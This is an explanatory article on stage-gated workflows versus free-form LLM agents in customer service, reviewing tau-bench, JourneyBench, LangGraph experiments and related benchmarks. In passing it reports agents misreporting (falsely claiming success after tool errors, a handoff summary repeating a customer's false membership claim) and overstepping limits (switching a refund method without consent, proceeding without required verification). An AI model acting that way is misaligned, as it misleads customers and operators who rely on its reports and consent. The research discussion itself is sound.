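# Stage-gated dialogue workflows and free-form agents in high-stakes deployments

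## Who decides the next step in a conversation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Companies and clinics now use these models to talk with customers and patients, who often need more than answers. The system may also have to establish who the person is, look up a record, apply a rule and change an entry in a database. A model that only produces text can do none of this, so developers give it tools, which are software functions with short descriptions of their purpose and the inputs they need. The model requests a function by producing a tool call. The surrounding software then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input for its next turn.

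Systems that use tools can differ in who decides the next step. A free-form agent is a language model that chooses its own next step and tools, in a loop, until it judges the task done. In a stage-gated workflow, developers divide the conversation into stages, and the model isn't free to choose when the next stage begins.

*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 engineering article by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, is a standard reference for the distinction between workflows and agents. It defines workflows as systems in which models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Schluntz and Zhang recommend starting with the simplest system that works. They write that workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictable handling, while agents suit problems whose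 steps can't be listed in advance, though agents cost more and their errors can compound. For customer service, they recommend a workflow that sorts refund requests into a separate process with its own prompts and tools, but they also call customer support a natural fit for more open-ended agents.

Other sources use "agent" more loosely. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a blog note on the article of the same name, complained that most people who use the term assume everyone shares their definition. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, a survey by Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a model plus a "harness" (the software that supplies its tools, memory and context) running in a loop. That definition covers both free-form and tightly staged agents, since a harness can include any amount of control.

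Fixed sequences are the older of the two designs. Telephone menus asked callers to press a key, and each key led to another recorded menu, a transfer or the end of the call. Rule-based chatbots worked in much the same way with typed text. A developer wrote the questions, the phrases that would count as answers and the reply to each. Because every path was written in advance, a company could inspect all of them, but a caller whose problem matched no option asked for an operator or gave up. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe early rule-based agents in general as robust in the situations they were designed for but brittle in others. They also see engineers moving back towards explicit control, with developers specifying the permitted transitions and the guardrails (separate checks that can block or rewrite a model's output) while the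 model makes local decisions.

### State machines and gates

The formal object behind a phone menu is a state machine. It consists of a finite set of states *S*, a set of possible inputs *X*, a start state, and a transition function *T*: *S* × *X* → *S* that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input. The machine is always in exactly one state. A simple refund procedure might look like this, with every pair missing from the table leaving the state unchanged:

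| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Identify (start) | account matches | Check eligibility |
| Identify | no match | Human colleague |
| Check eligibility | order qualifies | Confirm |
| Check eligibility | order does not qualify | Closed |
| Confirm | customer agrees | Pay |
| Confirm | customer declines | Closed |
| Pay | payment succeeds | Closed |
| Pay | payment fails | Human colleague |

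No input leads from Identify to Pay. Anyone can confirm this by reading the table, without running a test conversation, which is much of the appeal for auditors. However, the guarantee depends on the inputs being correct. "Account matches" can come straight from a database, but "Customer agrees" has to be interpreted, usually by a language model, from a sentence such as "go on then, if that's all you can do". If the input is wrong, the state machine will move to the wrong state even though it follows the table correctly.

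A gate is the test that a conversation must pass before it moves from one stage to the next. The orchestrator is the software outside the model that records the current stage, selects the instructions for that stage and routes the conversation to the next one.

### One refund under four designs

In one test case from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer wants her money back for a water bottle that cost $54.04. *τ-bench* tests customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer (a simulated user) while the agent works on the database of an invented shop. This example assumes that the shop's standard operating procedure, its written sequence of required steps, has the four working stages in the table above. Four designs divide control as follows.

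| Design | Who holds the current stage | Who operates the gate | Who controls the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only in the prompt | The model, by inference from the conversation | The model | The model |
| Orchestrator | The orchestrator, as a stored value | The orchestrator | The orchestrator offers them, the model calls them |
| Outside checker | The model by inference, the checker in its own record | The checker | The model requests, the checker releases or blocks |
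| Human approval | The model or an orchestrator, up to the payment | A person, for the payment | The model prepares the payment, the person releases it |

When the four steps are only described in the prompt, the model can call the payment function from the first message. If the customer writes that a colleague verified her by phone this morning, only the model's understanding of its instructions prevents an immediate payment. The tools may still enforce some rules. In τ-bench, the software rejects any payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The benchmark airline's baggage allowances, however, are only in the policy text, and the model has to enter the number of bags to charge for.

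An orchestrator begins the same conversation with its stored stage set to Identify. The model receives instructions about identification but none about refunds. Once the lookup function returns a match, code changes the stored stage to Check eligibility and swaps in the next instructions. The model writes every sentence the customer reads, but it does not control whether the eligibility check takes place. Developers can also withhold the payment function until the last stage (a phase-specific permission). Otherwise, the model can call that function before receiving the instructions for it.

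The full τ-bench case shows a limit of a fixed sequence of stages. The customer also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop permits only one return or exchange per order, and she wants to know what each option would save her, $54.04 or $41.64, before she picks one. The refund procedure has no stage for that comparison. A developer has to foresee it and add a stage, or give the model more freedom within an existing one.

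With an outside checker, the model keeps its full instructions and chooses its own steps, so it can make the comparison whenever the customer asks. Before its payment call takes effect, a separate program or a second language model checks the call against its own record of completed steps and blocks it if, for example, the customer never confirmed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a coded check is only as reliable as its rules, and that developers need to measure a learned check's error rate on the traffic it will actually handle. It also argues that a model judging another model's work adds most when it reads evidence the first model did not use. A checker that consults the log of the lookup function has better grounds for its decision than one that reads only the transcript and may take the sentence "I have verified your account" as proof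 of verification.

The last design sends the prepared refund to a person. Anthropic's article also describes agents that pause at checkpoints for human feedback. The person can notice something odd about a request that no rule anticipated, but typically works from what the model has written. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports an airline test in which the customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. OpenAI's GPT-5 looked her up and found that her membership level was "regular", but then transferred her to a human agent with a summary that called her a Gold member. Anyone who approved compensation based on that summary would have relied on her false claim.

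Human attention is also scarce. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. In another evaluation they cite, two systems differed by 0.3 points in unaided accuracy, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

### How errors accumulate over a long procedure

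Real procedures often have more than four steps. Suppose that a procedure has ten, and that the model follows each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it follows all ten is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so nearly one conversation in five omits or breaks something. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. With a step accuracy of *p*, the chance of a flawless run falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 98% accuracy that chance drops below one half at the 35th step, and at 99% it does so at the 69th. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of procedure that a model can complete.

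The calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that no error gets repaired. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Without independence, ten steps that each fail in 2% of conversations can leave anywhere from 80% to 98% of conversations flawless. The share is 80% if no two failures occur in the same conversation, and 98% if they all occur in the same 2% of conversations. A confused customer or a garbled record can easily cause several failures at once, which raises the share above the 82% expected under independence.

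It is also doubtful that a model's accuracy stays constant from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them on every turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start. It fell further as the researchers planted more wrong totals in the history. The planted errors also affected larger models, but not "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The task isolates the execution of a known plan, but it differs greatly from a refund conversation, where the customer may object to a mistake and so get it corrected.

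Repairing errors may matter most. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small probabilistic model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of final failure. If errors are never repaired, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovery at each step, about 60% survive. The parameters are invented, but they show how a gate could help without making the AI model more accurate at any single step. It could raise the chance that somebody notices a missing check while there is still time to correct the omission.

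Some evidence suggests that agents left to themselves are poor at noticing their errors. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them attempts to answer research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs the agents did nothing with it. An agent or a tool raised an alarm in 31% of all the runs, and none of the responses removed the error. A language model annotated the runs, one instance per run. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

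### Consistency over repeated attempts

An average success rate hides another problem. Two customers with the same request may get different treatment, because a model samples its wording and small differences early in a conversation can lead to different actions later. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

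C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The ratio is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes, and the benchmark averages it over tasks.

If an agent succeeds in three of four runs of a task, its pass^1 is 3/4, or 0.75. Four runs form six pairs, three of which contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. The only group of four includes the failure, so pass^4 is 0. This is a rough estimate for a single task, since an agent with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all four independent runs about 32% of the time, but the errors average out over many tasks.

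Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This makes sense when tests can pick out the working program and discard the rest, but a customer has only one conversation and cannot discard it. In the original τ-bench tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of retail attempts, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was higher because the model completed some tasks nearly every time and was erratic on others. GPT-4o is long outdated, but *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, still reports results using pass^k.

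### A correct outcome and a valid process

An agent succeeds in τ-bench if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, in breach of the policy, and still receive full marks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) raises the same objection to the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, using the example of a customer who wants to cancel duplicate bookings among her seven flight reservations. The agent should retrieve all seven and verify the cancellations afterwards, but the score depends on the final state of the database and the agent's closing message.

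Process validity means that the system took the required steps in the required order. It is separate from whether the outcome was correct. A system can refund the right person without anyone checking her identity, or complete every step in order and still refund the wrong item.

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents complete a task but mishandle the conversation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then judged each conversation on six criteria: compliance with policy, accurate statements about policy, accurate statements about data, agreement between claimed and executed actions, respect for the customer's wishes, and answers to the customer's questions. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one criterion, and the researchers call these runs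 "corrupt successes". Excluding them lowered GPT-5's pass^4 in retail, the share of tasks completed in all four runs, from 0.58 to 0.24. It also reversed the retail ranking of the other two models, as Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61% to 27%.

These figures count every breach equally, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does, and two of the six points concern service more than procedure. The paper's manual review of all 131 airline cases flagged by the judge confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, but the review did not measure how many breaches the judge missed.

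An agent that succeeds every time may still take different actions each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores consistency of outcome and consistency of path separately, and notes that varying action sequences make compliance audits harder. One of its measures counts the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. If one refund goes identify, check, confirm, pay and the next goes identify, confirm, check, pay, two edits are needed across four actions, so the pair scores 0.5 even though both customers receive their money. An orchestrator that fixes the order of those four actions prevents this variation.

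A stage gate does not ensure that what the model says within a stage is true. In one airline case that Cao and colleagues read, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m., although the lookup had returned 23:00. The customer confirmed the change, so a gate that waited for confirmation would have opened. The customer had chosen to receive the refund on a travel certificate, but the airline's software refused because its code prohibited this. The model then switched to a gift card without asking, which broke a consent rule that existed only in the policy text. The benchmark still awarded full marks. A gate that required fresh confirmation for each payment method would have stopped the switch, but it would not have caught the wrong departure time.

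## The JourneyBench test of showing a model one step at a time

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the four designs from the refund example, the rule that exists only in the prompt and the orchestrator. (IVR, or interactive voice response, is the industry's name for the telephone menu.) Its benchmark, JourneyBench, consists of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications. The orchestrated agent followed the procedures better on average, but for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the whole advantage came from conversations in which a tool failed or the customer lacked necessary information.

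### A loan procedure as a graph

JourneyBench represents each procedure as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to an earlier node. Each node covers one task and contains its description, its steps in plain language, its tools, and the conditions that determine the next node.

The loan procedure consists of identity verification, credit evaluation, financial assessment, risk assessment and a decision. The risk-assessment node has one tool, Risk Evaluation, which takes the applicant's financial status ("Good", "Fair" or "Poor") and returns riskLevel. If riskLevel is "acceptable", the conversation moves to node 7, and if it is "high", to node 8. If an agent skipped from the credit check to approval, the applicant might be pleased, but the lender would have made a loan without assessing the risk.

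A language model drafted ten such graphs, and five contact-centre workers judged each one on its logic, coherence and difficulty. Four graphs passed every check with all five reviewers, and the researchers used three of them. Software then listed every path through each graph. For each path, the researchers fixed the tool results in advance to lead the conversation down that path. For example, if a path required an acceptable risk, Risk Evaluation returned "acceptable" whatever the applicant said. GPT-4o played the customer, following a script that listed which tasks to request and which details to supply.

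The conversations come in three versions. In the first, every tool works and the customer has all the details. In the second, a tool returns an error, and in the third, the customer lacks a detail that a tool needs, such as an account number. In the last two, the model should stop at the blocked step, so the researchers edited the list of expected calls to remove those that could no longer follow.

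### The static and dynamic agents

The static-prompt agent receives the whole procedure in one prompt, along with the tools for every node. If-then statements replace the arrows. For example, after the identity check, the credit section is accessible only if the identity status equals "valid". The prompt also includes instructions to keep track of the current section and use only the tools listed there.

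The dynamic-prompt agent receives one node at a time. After each tool call, the orchestrator checks the result against the node's conditions in code. When a condition holds, it replaces the agent's instructions and tools with those of the next node.

Suppose an applicant gives the ID "user789". The dynamic agent starts with only the Identity Verification tool, whereas the static agent has the credit tools from the first message. Once Identity Verification returns "valid", the orchestrator opens the credit node, which has one tool for fetching the credit report and another for analysing the score. If Identity Verification returns a server error instead, no condition is met and the credit tools never appear for the dynamic agent.

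A node can contain several tools, which gives a customer some room to change course. In one conversation, an applicant said they were salaried and then corrected this to self-employed, and the dynamic agent collected the income details again without restarting the procedure. Correcting something from an earlier node is harder because the graph has no arrow leading back.

### How JourneyBench scores a conversation

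The benchmark's measure, the User Journey Coverage Score, compares the agent's tool calls with the expected sequence. Any missing, extra or misordered call gives the conversation a score of zero. If the sequence matches exactly, then

score = number of correct parameters / number of expected parameters,

and the benchmark averages this over all conversations.

One loan path has four expected calls with one detail each: the applicant's ID for both the identity check and the credit report, the credit score for the analysis, and the financial status for the risk evaluation. An agent that makes all four calls in order but enters a credit score of 700 instead of 720 scores 3/4, or 0.75. If it leaves out the risk evaluation or makes one call twice, it scores zero, even if every detail is right. The mistaken 700 comes from a real test conversation in which GPT-4o, under both designs, copied an example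 value from the tool's description instead of using the customer's figure.

This is a strict measure of process validity, but it covers only the tool calls, not the quality of the evidence behind them. In the dynamic version of that conversation, the agent fetched the credit report and then asked the applicant for the score, which a real lender would take from the report. The calls were still in the right order because the procedure allowed the applicant to supply the score.

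### Where the orchestrator helped

GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the static prompt and 0.717 with the dynamic one. GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.437 to 0.649, so the cheaper model with an orchestrator outscored the larger GPT-4o without one. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 0.253 to 0.578, and Llama 3.3 from 0.252 to 0.330. The breakdown by conversation type is more informative than these averages. Each cell gives the static score, then the dynamic score.

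| Model | Everything works | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 |

When nothing went wrong in the conversation, the orchestrator did not improve either GPT model's score, because both could follow the long if-then prompt as well as they followed single nodes. When a tool failed, the orchestrator raised GPT-4o's score by 35 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 49. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's score more than doubled with the orchestrator even when nothing went wrong. A model that struggles with the full prompt may therefore benefit from the structure on ordinary calls too.

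The published average of 0.717 for GPT-4o with the dynamic prompt looks wrong, because the three scores above average 0.753. For the other seven combinations of model and design, the mean of the three scores matches the published average, which comes from a breakdown by industry, to within 0.001. That breakdown gives GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the same telecommunications score, 0.646. A score of 0.754 for GPT-4o would remove the discrepancy, so a copying error is plausible. The pattern doesn't depend on this average, since GPT-4o-mini also shows it and its figures agree.

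The averages also give each type of conversation equal weight, while a working contact centre presumably has a smaller share of failures. If a tool failed in 5% of calls and the customer lacked information in another 10%, GPT-4o would average about 0.80 with the static prompt and 0.84 with the dynamic one, a gain of 4 points instead of 19. The calls with a tool failure or missing information may still matter most to a bank or a regulator, because they include the customers whose identity nobody could confirm.

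### Proceeding when the procedure says stop

Balaji and colleagues read low-scoring conversations and found that the static agent often went ahead without a required detail or an earlier result. In one case, a telecommunications customer didn't have their customer ID. The static agent, running GPT-4o, replied "No problem at all!" and offered to check for an outage or discuss upgrades. The dynamic agent, running GPT-4o-mini, said it couldn't verify the account without the ID. In another case, the verification tool returned a server error and the customer asked about an outage downtown instead. The static agent reported an outage, while the dynamic agent said it had no tool for that check.

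The simulated customer's instructions make this a demanding test. If an error prevents the agent from finishing a task, the customer may move on to the next one. Before hanging up, the customer must also list all its tasks and try to get the incomplete ones done. The static agent may face several requests to continue while it has access to every tool. The dynamic agent can't skip ahead in response, because it doesn't have the later tools.

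A failed tool also shortens the task, which explains why GPT-4o-mini with the dynamic prompt scored 0.816 when a tool failed and only 0.718 when everything worked. By the same arithmetic as for the ten-step procedure, a model that gets each call right 90% of the time completes four calls without error 66% of the time and two calls 81% of the time. The static agents' task was shortened too, so tool failures hurt GPT-4o more than its fall from 0.871 to 0.511 suggests.

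Even the dynamic agent had trouble with missing information. The orchestrator acts on tool results, but the model decides whether it has enough information to call a tool in the current node, and it can invent a missing value. The simulated customer may have caused some of the lost points. In one shopping conversation, the customer's script contained no payment method, so the procedure should have stopped. The simulated customer made up a payment method, and the agent validated the order.

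Whether stopping served the customer in the outage example is also debatable. News of a local outage isn't private, and a telephone company might reasonably give it to anyone who asks. JourneyBench counts the answer as an error because the graph places verification first. The score therefore measures whether a model follows the procedure, and whether that is good for customers depends on how well the procedure is written.

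### What the comparison leaves open

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce benchmark that also limits tools by node, notes that a forbidden action can be absent because the model rejected it, because the model failed to act at all, or because the software never offered the tool. JourneyBench's score doesn't distinguish between these. The reason may not matter to a company that only wants to prevent unauthorised calls, but it matters for design. If most of the gain comes from withholding tools, phase-specific permissions could achieve it while leaving the full procedure in the prompt.

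The dynamic agent differs from the static one in three ways: it has shorter instructions, it has fewer tools, and code computes its transitions. The two agents nearly tied in undisturbed conversations, where the static agent should also have done worse if prompt length had been the main difficulty for the GPT models. This suggests that withheld tools and coded transitions account for most of the dynamic agent's advantage, although each would need to be tested separately to confirm it.

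The static agent was also not the strongest possible baseline. The researchers left out ReAct, a method in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action, because it would be too slow for live customer service. They used default settings and published the scores without error bars. The tie between 0.871 and 0.873 could easily hide a difference of a few points, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 35 or 49 points.

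All four authors work for Observe.AI, a company that sells customer-service agents. On its product page, *Agentic AI for customers*, the company promises to "enforce required actions" such as authentication and compliance checks. The authors built both agents they compared, so an independent rerun would be very useful. They also report that the dynamic design handles more than 6,000 calls a day in clients' contact centres. This is evidence that companies use the design, but not that it is beneficial, since the figure comes with no comparison group and no rates of error, complaint or resolution.

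JourneyBench used a model judge to rate the realism of its simulated conversations, including their tone and whether the agent understood the request. The conversations scored 84%, which the paper describes as comparable to real calls. The score is some evidence that the dialogue is realistic, but little evidence of how often real customers press on after a failed identity check.

### Related tests with newer models

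The four models in JourneyBench date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of its static and dynamic agents with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is an experiment in *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which used a benchmark of service tasks in seven domains where the right response is sometimes to act and sometimes to refuse. The software showed the model only the active step of a procedure but left every tool usable. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on tasks that called for refusal rose from 86.3% when the model saw the whole procedure to 93.9% when it saw only the active step. Accuracy on tasks that called for action went from 91.7% to 91.0%. This resembles the JourneyBench pattern, but withheld tools can't explain it here because the model could use every tool throughout.

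A third version put the active step first and kept the full procedure below it. It reached 91.3% on refusals, so most of the gain came from drawing the model's attention to the current step rather than from hiding the other steps.

The same experiment contradicts JourneyBench on small models. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 75.2% to 48.8% on banking tasks when it saw one step at a time, and it often kept running checks after it had done what the customer asked. The results most likely differ because JourneyBench uses code to move the conversation to the next step, while Yu and colleagues' system requires the model to report its own progress through a bookkeeping tool, an extra task that a weak model can get wrong.

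Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) found in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that agents need less outside structure when they reason before each reply. A simulated user led an agent through a ten-step purchasing project, cancelling one step and bringing up finished ones again. A run succeeded only if the agent made no mistakes in 44 turns. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of runs when it worked from the transcript alone and in 98% when software gave it an instruction each turn and blocked invalid actions. With reasoning, the figures were 80% and 95%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 of its runs from the transcript alone when it reasoned and was told that each step should happen once. The sample is small, but it shows that a capable model with clear rules can sometimes do without such software.

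One-step delivery also has drawbacks. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials on written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, with four open-weight models and no customer to talk to. A server released each instruction only after the model reported finishing the previous one. The share of runs in which a model used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. But the share of correct answers fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three larger models. The losses were greatest in procedures with many branches, where it helps to look ahead. One-step delivery also cost two to three times as much. For the smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, the share of answers that were both correct and reached by using the tools rose by 6.5 points.

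Requiring only half the expected tools makes the method look better than it is. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, adherence for the strongest model, Kimi K2.5, fell from 89% to 83% under one-step delivery, although they caution that the benchmark doesn't record exactly which tools each task needs. In a test built with LangGraph, a library for staged agents, putting the whole procedure in the prompt also worked better.

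Newer models still handle failed tools badly. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes agents that respond to an error by guessing device identifiers and then falsely report success. In *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of multi-step tasks when the tools worked and 27% when one tool returned a permanent error. However, three-quarters of those tasks could be completed another way, so the right response was usually to find it. An agent limited to one node's tools might be unable to do so unless a developer had foreseen the failure and put the substitute in the same node.

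Agents can also fail when the prompt contains the right rule. In *Context2Agent Bench*, a later benchmark that shares an author with JourneyBench, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) analysed 15,571 support conversations with agents that newer models had built. In most failures, the agent already had the rule it needed. For the Salesforce benchmark, Banerjee and colleagues ran sixteen mostly recent models on tasks that included a prohibition. The agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%, so most of the failures were in work that the agents were allowed to do. This indicates that such failures would remain after software limits the tools at each node.

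## The LangGraph test of putting the whole procedure in the prompt

An orchestrator can also introduce errors. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same procedures in two ways. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt and tracked its own position. The other received one step at a time from the LangGraph library. The agent with the full prompt did better in all three domains, the opposite of JourneyBench's average result. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the most capable models no longer need orchestration for conversations that follow a known procedure, and that it worsens the results.

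### Two ways to run a flowchart

The three procedures cover travel booking, technical support for the video-calling program Zoom, and insurance claims. The travel and Zoom graphs each have 14 nodes, including three decision hubs, which are nodes with several outgoing arrows. Insurance has 55 nodes and six hubs, and runs from intake through coverage and settlement to follow-up. The graphs contain loops, so a claims agent can go back and forth with a customer over a settlement offer.

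The first travel hub lists what the agent must know before it presents options: the destination, the dates, the number of travellers and a budget range. Four arrows lead out of the hub, one each for missing information, unclear information, complete information and a customer who gives up.

The full-prompt agent gets all of this as numbered steps with "go to" rules, and makes one model call per reply. The orchestrated agent gets the same general instructions but only the current node's text. At a hub, LangGraph makes an additional call in which Claude reads the conversation and picks one of the arrows. Claude therefore does the routing in both designs, but the orchestrator turns Claude's choice into a fixed next node, whereas the full-prompt agent can reconsider its position in the procedure with every reply.

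Claude also simulated the customers, using a script with details such as budget and temperament but no flowchart. Each design handled 200 scenarios per domain, for a total of 1,200 conversations. Claude then scored each conversation, without being told which design had produced it, from one to five on each of these criteria: task success, correct use of the customer's information, consistency, handling of changes and ambiguity, and naturalness.

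### Failure rates under two judges

Dennis and colleagues count a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success, which mostly means the conversation was unfinished. In the travel rubric, a 3 means the agent completed the middle stages but never reached a clear end, and a 2 means it got stuck.

| Procedure | Failures with the full prompt | Failures with LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
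| Travel booking | 23 of 200 (11.5%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| Zoom support | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |
| Insurance claims | 10 of 200 (5%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |

Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The full prompt also had higher average scores on every criterion in every domain, by 0.16 to 0.63 points. Procedure size doesn't predict the failures, since both designs failed more often on the 14-node travel procedure than on the 55-node insurance one.

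A model judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, and Claude's naturalness scores look suspicious. Its instructions were to give a 5 rarely and a 3 or 4 to most competent conversations, but it gave a 5 for naturalness to all 400 full-prompt conversations about travel and Zoom.

Dennis and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again with the same rubric. Of the 15 comparisons (five criteria in three domains), 11 significantly favoured the full prompt and none favoured LangGraph. The full prompt kept its advantage in task success, correct use of information and consistency in all three domains. The naturalness gap, which had been as large as 0.4 points, shrank to 0.06 or less. In the Zoom and insurance domains, LangGraph scored slightly higher for handling changes, though not significantly. The researchers suspect this is due to a rule that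 caps the score at 3 when the customer poses no challenge, which could penalise a conversation for going smoothly.

The published failure rates come only from Claude's scores, but GPT-4.1's averages put a limit on what its own rates could be. If a share *f* of conversations scores 3 or less, the average can't exceed

3*f* + 5(1 − *f*) = 5 − 2*f*.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, LangGraph's travel conversations averaged 4.69 for task success, so at most about 15.5% of them failed, compared with 24% when Claude was the judge. The full prompt averaged 4.89, so at most 5.5% failed, compared with 11.5% with Claude. The full prompt did better with both judges, but the absolute failure rates in travel depend heavily on which judge is used.

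### Proposed causes

Dennis and colleagues blame three mechanisms. The model's reasoning is fragmented because it writes each reply with only one node's instructions, without the later steps of the procedure. The router can choose the wrong next node. A node's instructions can also conflict with the conversation, for example by telling the model to ask for information the customer has already given.

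One of the full-prompt conversations shows how routing can fail even when the router interprets the message correctly. A traveller chose an itinerary and also asked about art galleries in the area. The hub has one arrow for a customer who has picked an option and another for a customer with a question, and a router has to pick one. The full-prompt agent could answer the question and keep track of the choice. In insurance, a routing mistake can do more harm. If the router misclassifies a claim at intake, the agent asks the wrong questions, checks the wrong coverage and leaves the claim unresolved.

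The router would not have to be very inaccurate to explain the results. The published averages for turns and calls imply about 3.6 routing calls per insurance conversation. Suppose that a fraction *e* of routing decisions ruins a conversation, independently of everything else, and that this accounts for the whole difference between the designs. Then

(1 − *e*)^3.6 = 0.83 / 0.95,

which gives *e* ≈ 3.7%. The same calculation for travel, with about two routing calls, gives roughly 7%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weak point in their purchasing-project test, where the software gates were limited by the component that matched each message to a step.

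However, the experiment can't show how much each mechanism contributed. Dennis and colleagues read failed conversations but don't report how many failures each cause produced. The two designs also differ in both what the model reads and how routing works. A third version, with LangGraph's routing and the full procedure in every prompt, would have helped separate these effects.

### What the orchestrated model could see

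"Fragmented" might suggest that the orchestrated model forgot earlier parts of the conversation, and Dennis and colleagues explain one failure this way. They report that LangGraph stored the conversation history and that the router used it, but they don't say whether the model also received it when writing replies.

The token counts suggest that the orchestrated model saw the whole conversation and was missing only the rest of the procedure. (A token is a short piece of text.) In travel, the full-prompt agent used about 3,180 tokens per call and the orchestrated agent about 1,630. The difference of 1,550 is close to the length of the travel procedure, which has 6,011 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens. In insurance, the difference is about 4,300 tokens and the procedure has about 4,000. If the orchestrated model had also lacked the history, the differences should have been larger. Giving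 the model the history is also a normal way to use the library, since LangChain's official *Graph API* documentation describes storing messages in a shared state that the nodes can read.

Two of the transcripts that Dennis and colleagues present as evidence are weaker than they seem. In the travel example, four friends want to visit Spain and have €2,600. The simulated customer first calls this a total, and the orchestrated agent plans on that basis until the customer objects that the budget was per person. The researchers conclude that the orchestrator lost the information between nodes, but the agent had followed the customer's own description, and the customer's script never specified either meaning.

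In the Zoom example, nobody in a meeting can hear the customer, who is using a browser on a Mac. Both agents suggest checking whether the Mac allows the browser to use the microphone. With the full prompt, the simulated customer finds that permission is off and turns it on, which solves the problem. With LangGraph, the customer replies that Chrome already has permission, and the conversation continues without a solution. Dennis and colleagues say the full-prompt agent had a better view of the problem, although both agents gave the same advice and the simulated customer made up different answers.

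An insurance transcript supports their explanation better. A customer who has hit a deer describes the accident and the damage, then asks how long the claim will take. The orchestrator moves to a coverage node, where the agent asks for details the customer has already given. The conversation repeats itself and never reaches a settlement. If the model had the history, as the token counts suggest, the problem looks like a routing error or a conflict between the node's instructions and the conversation, rather than a failure to recall it.

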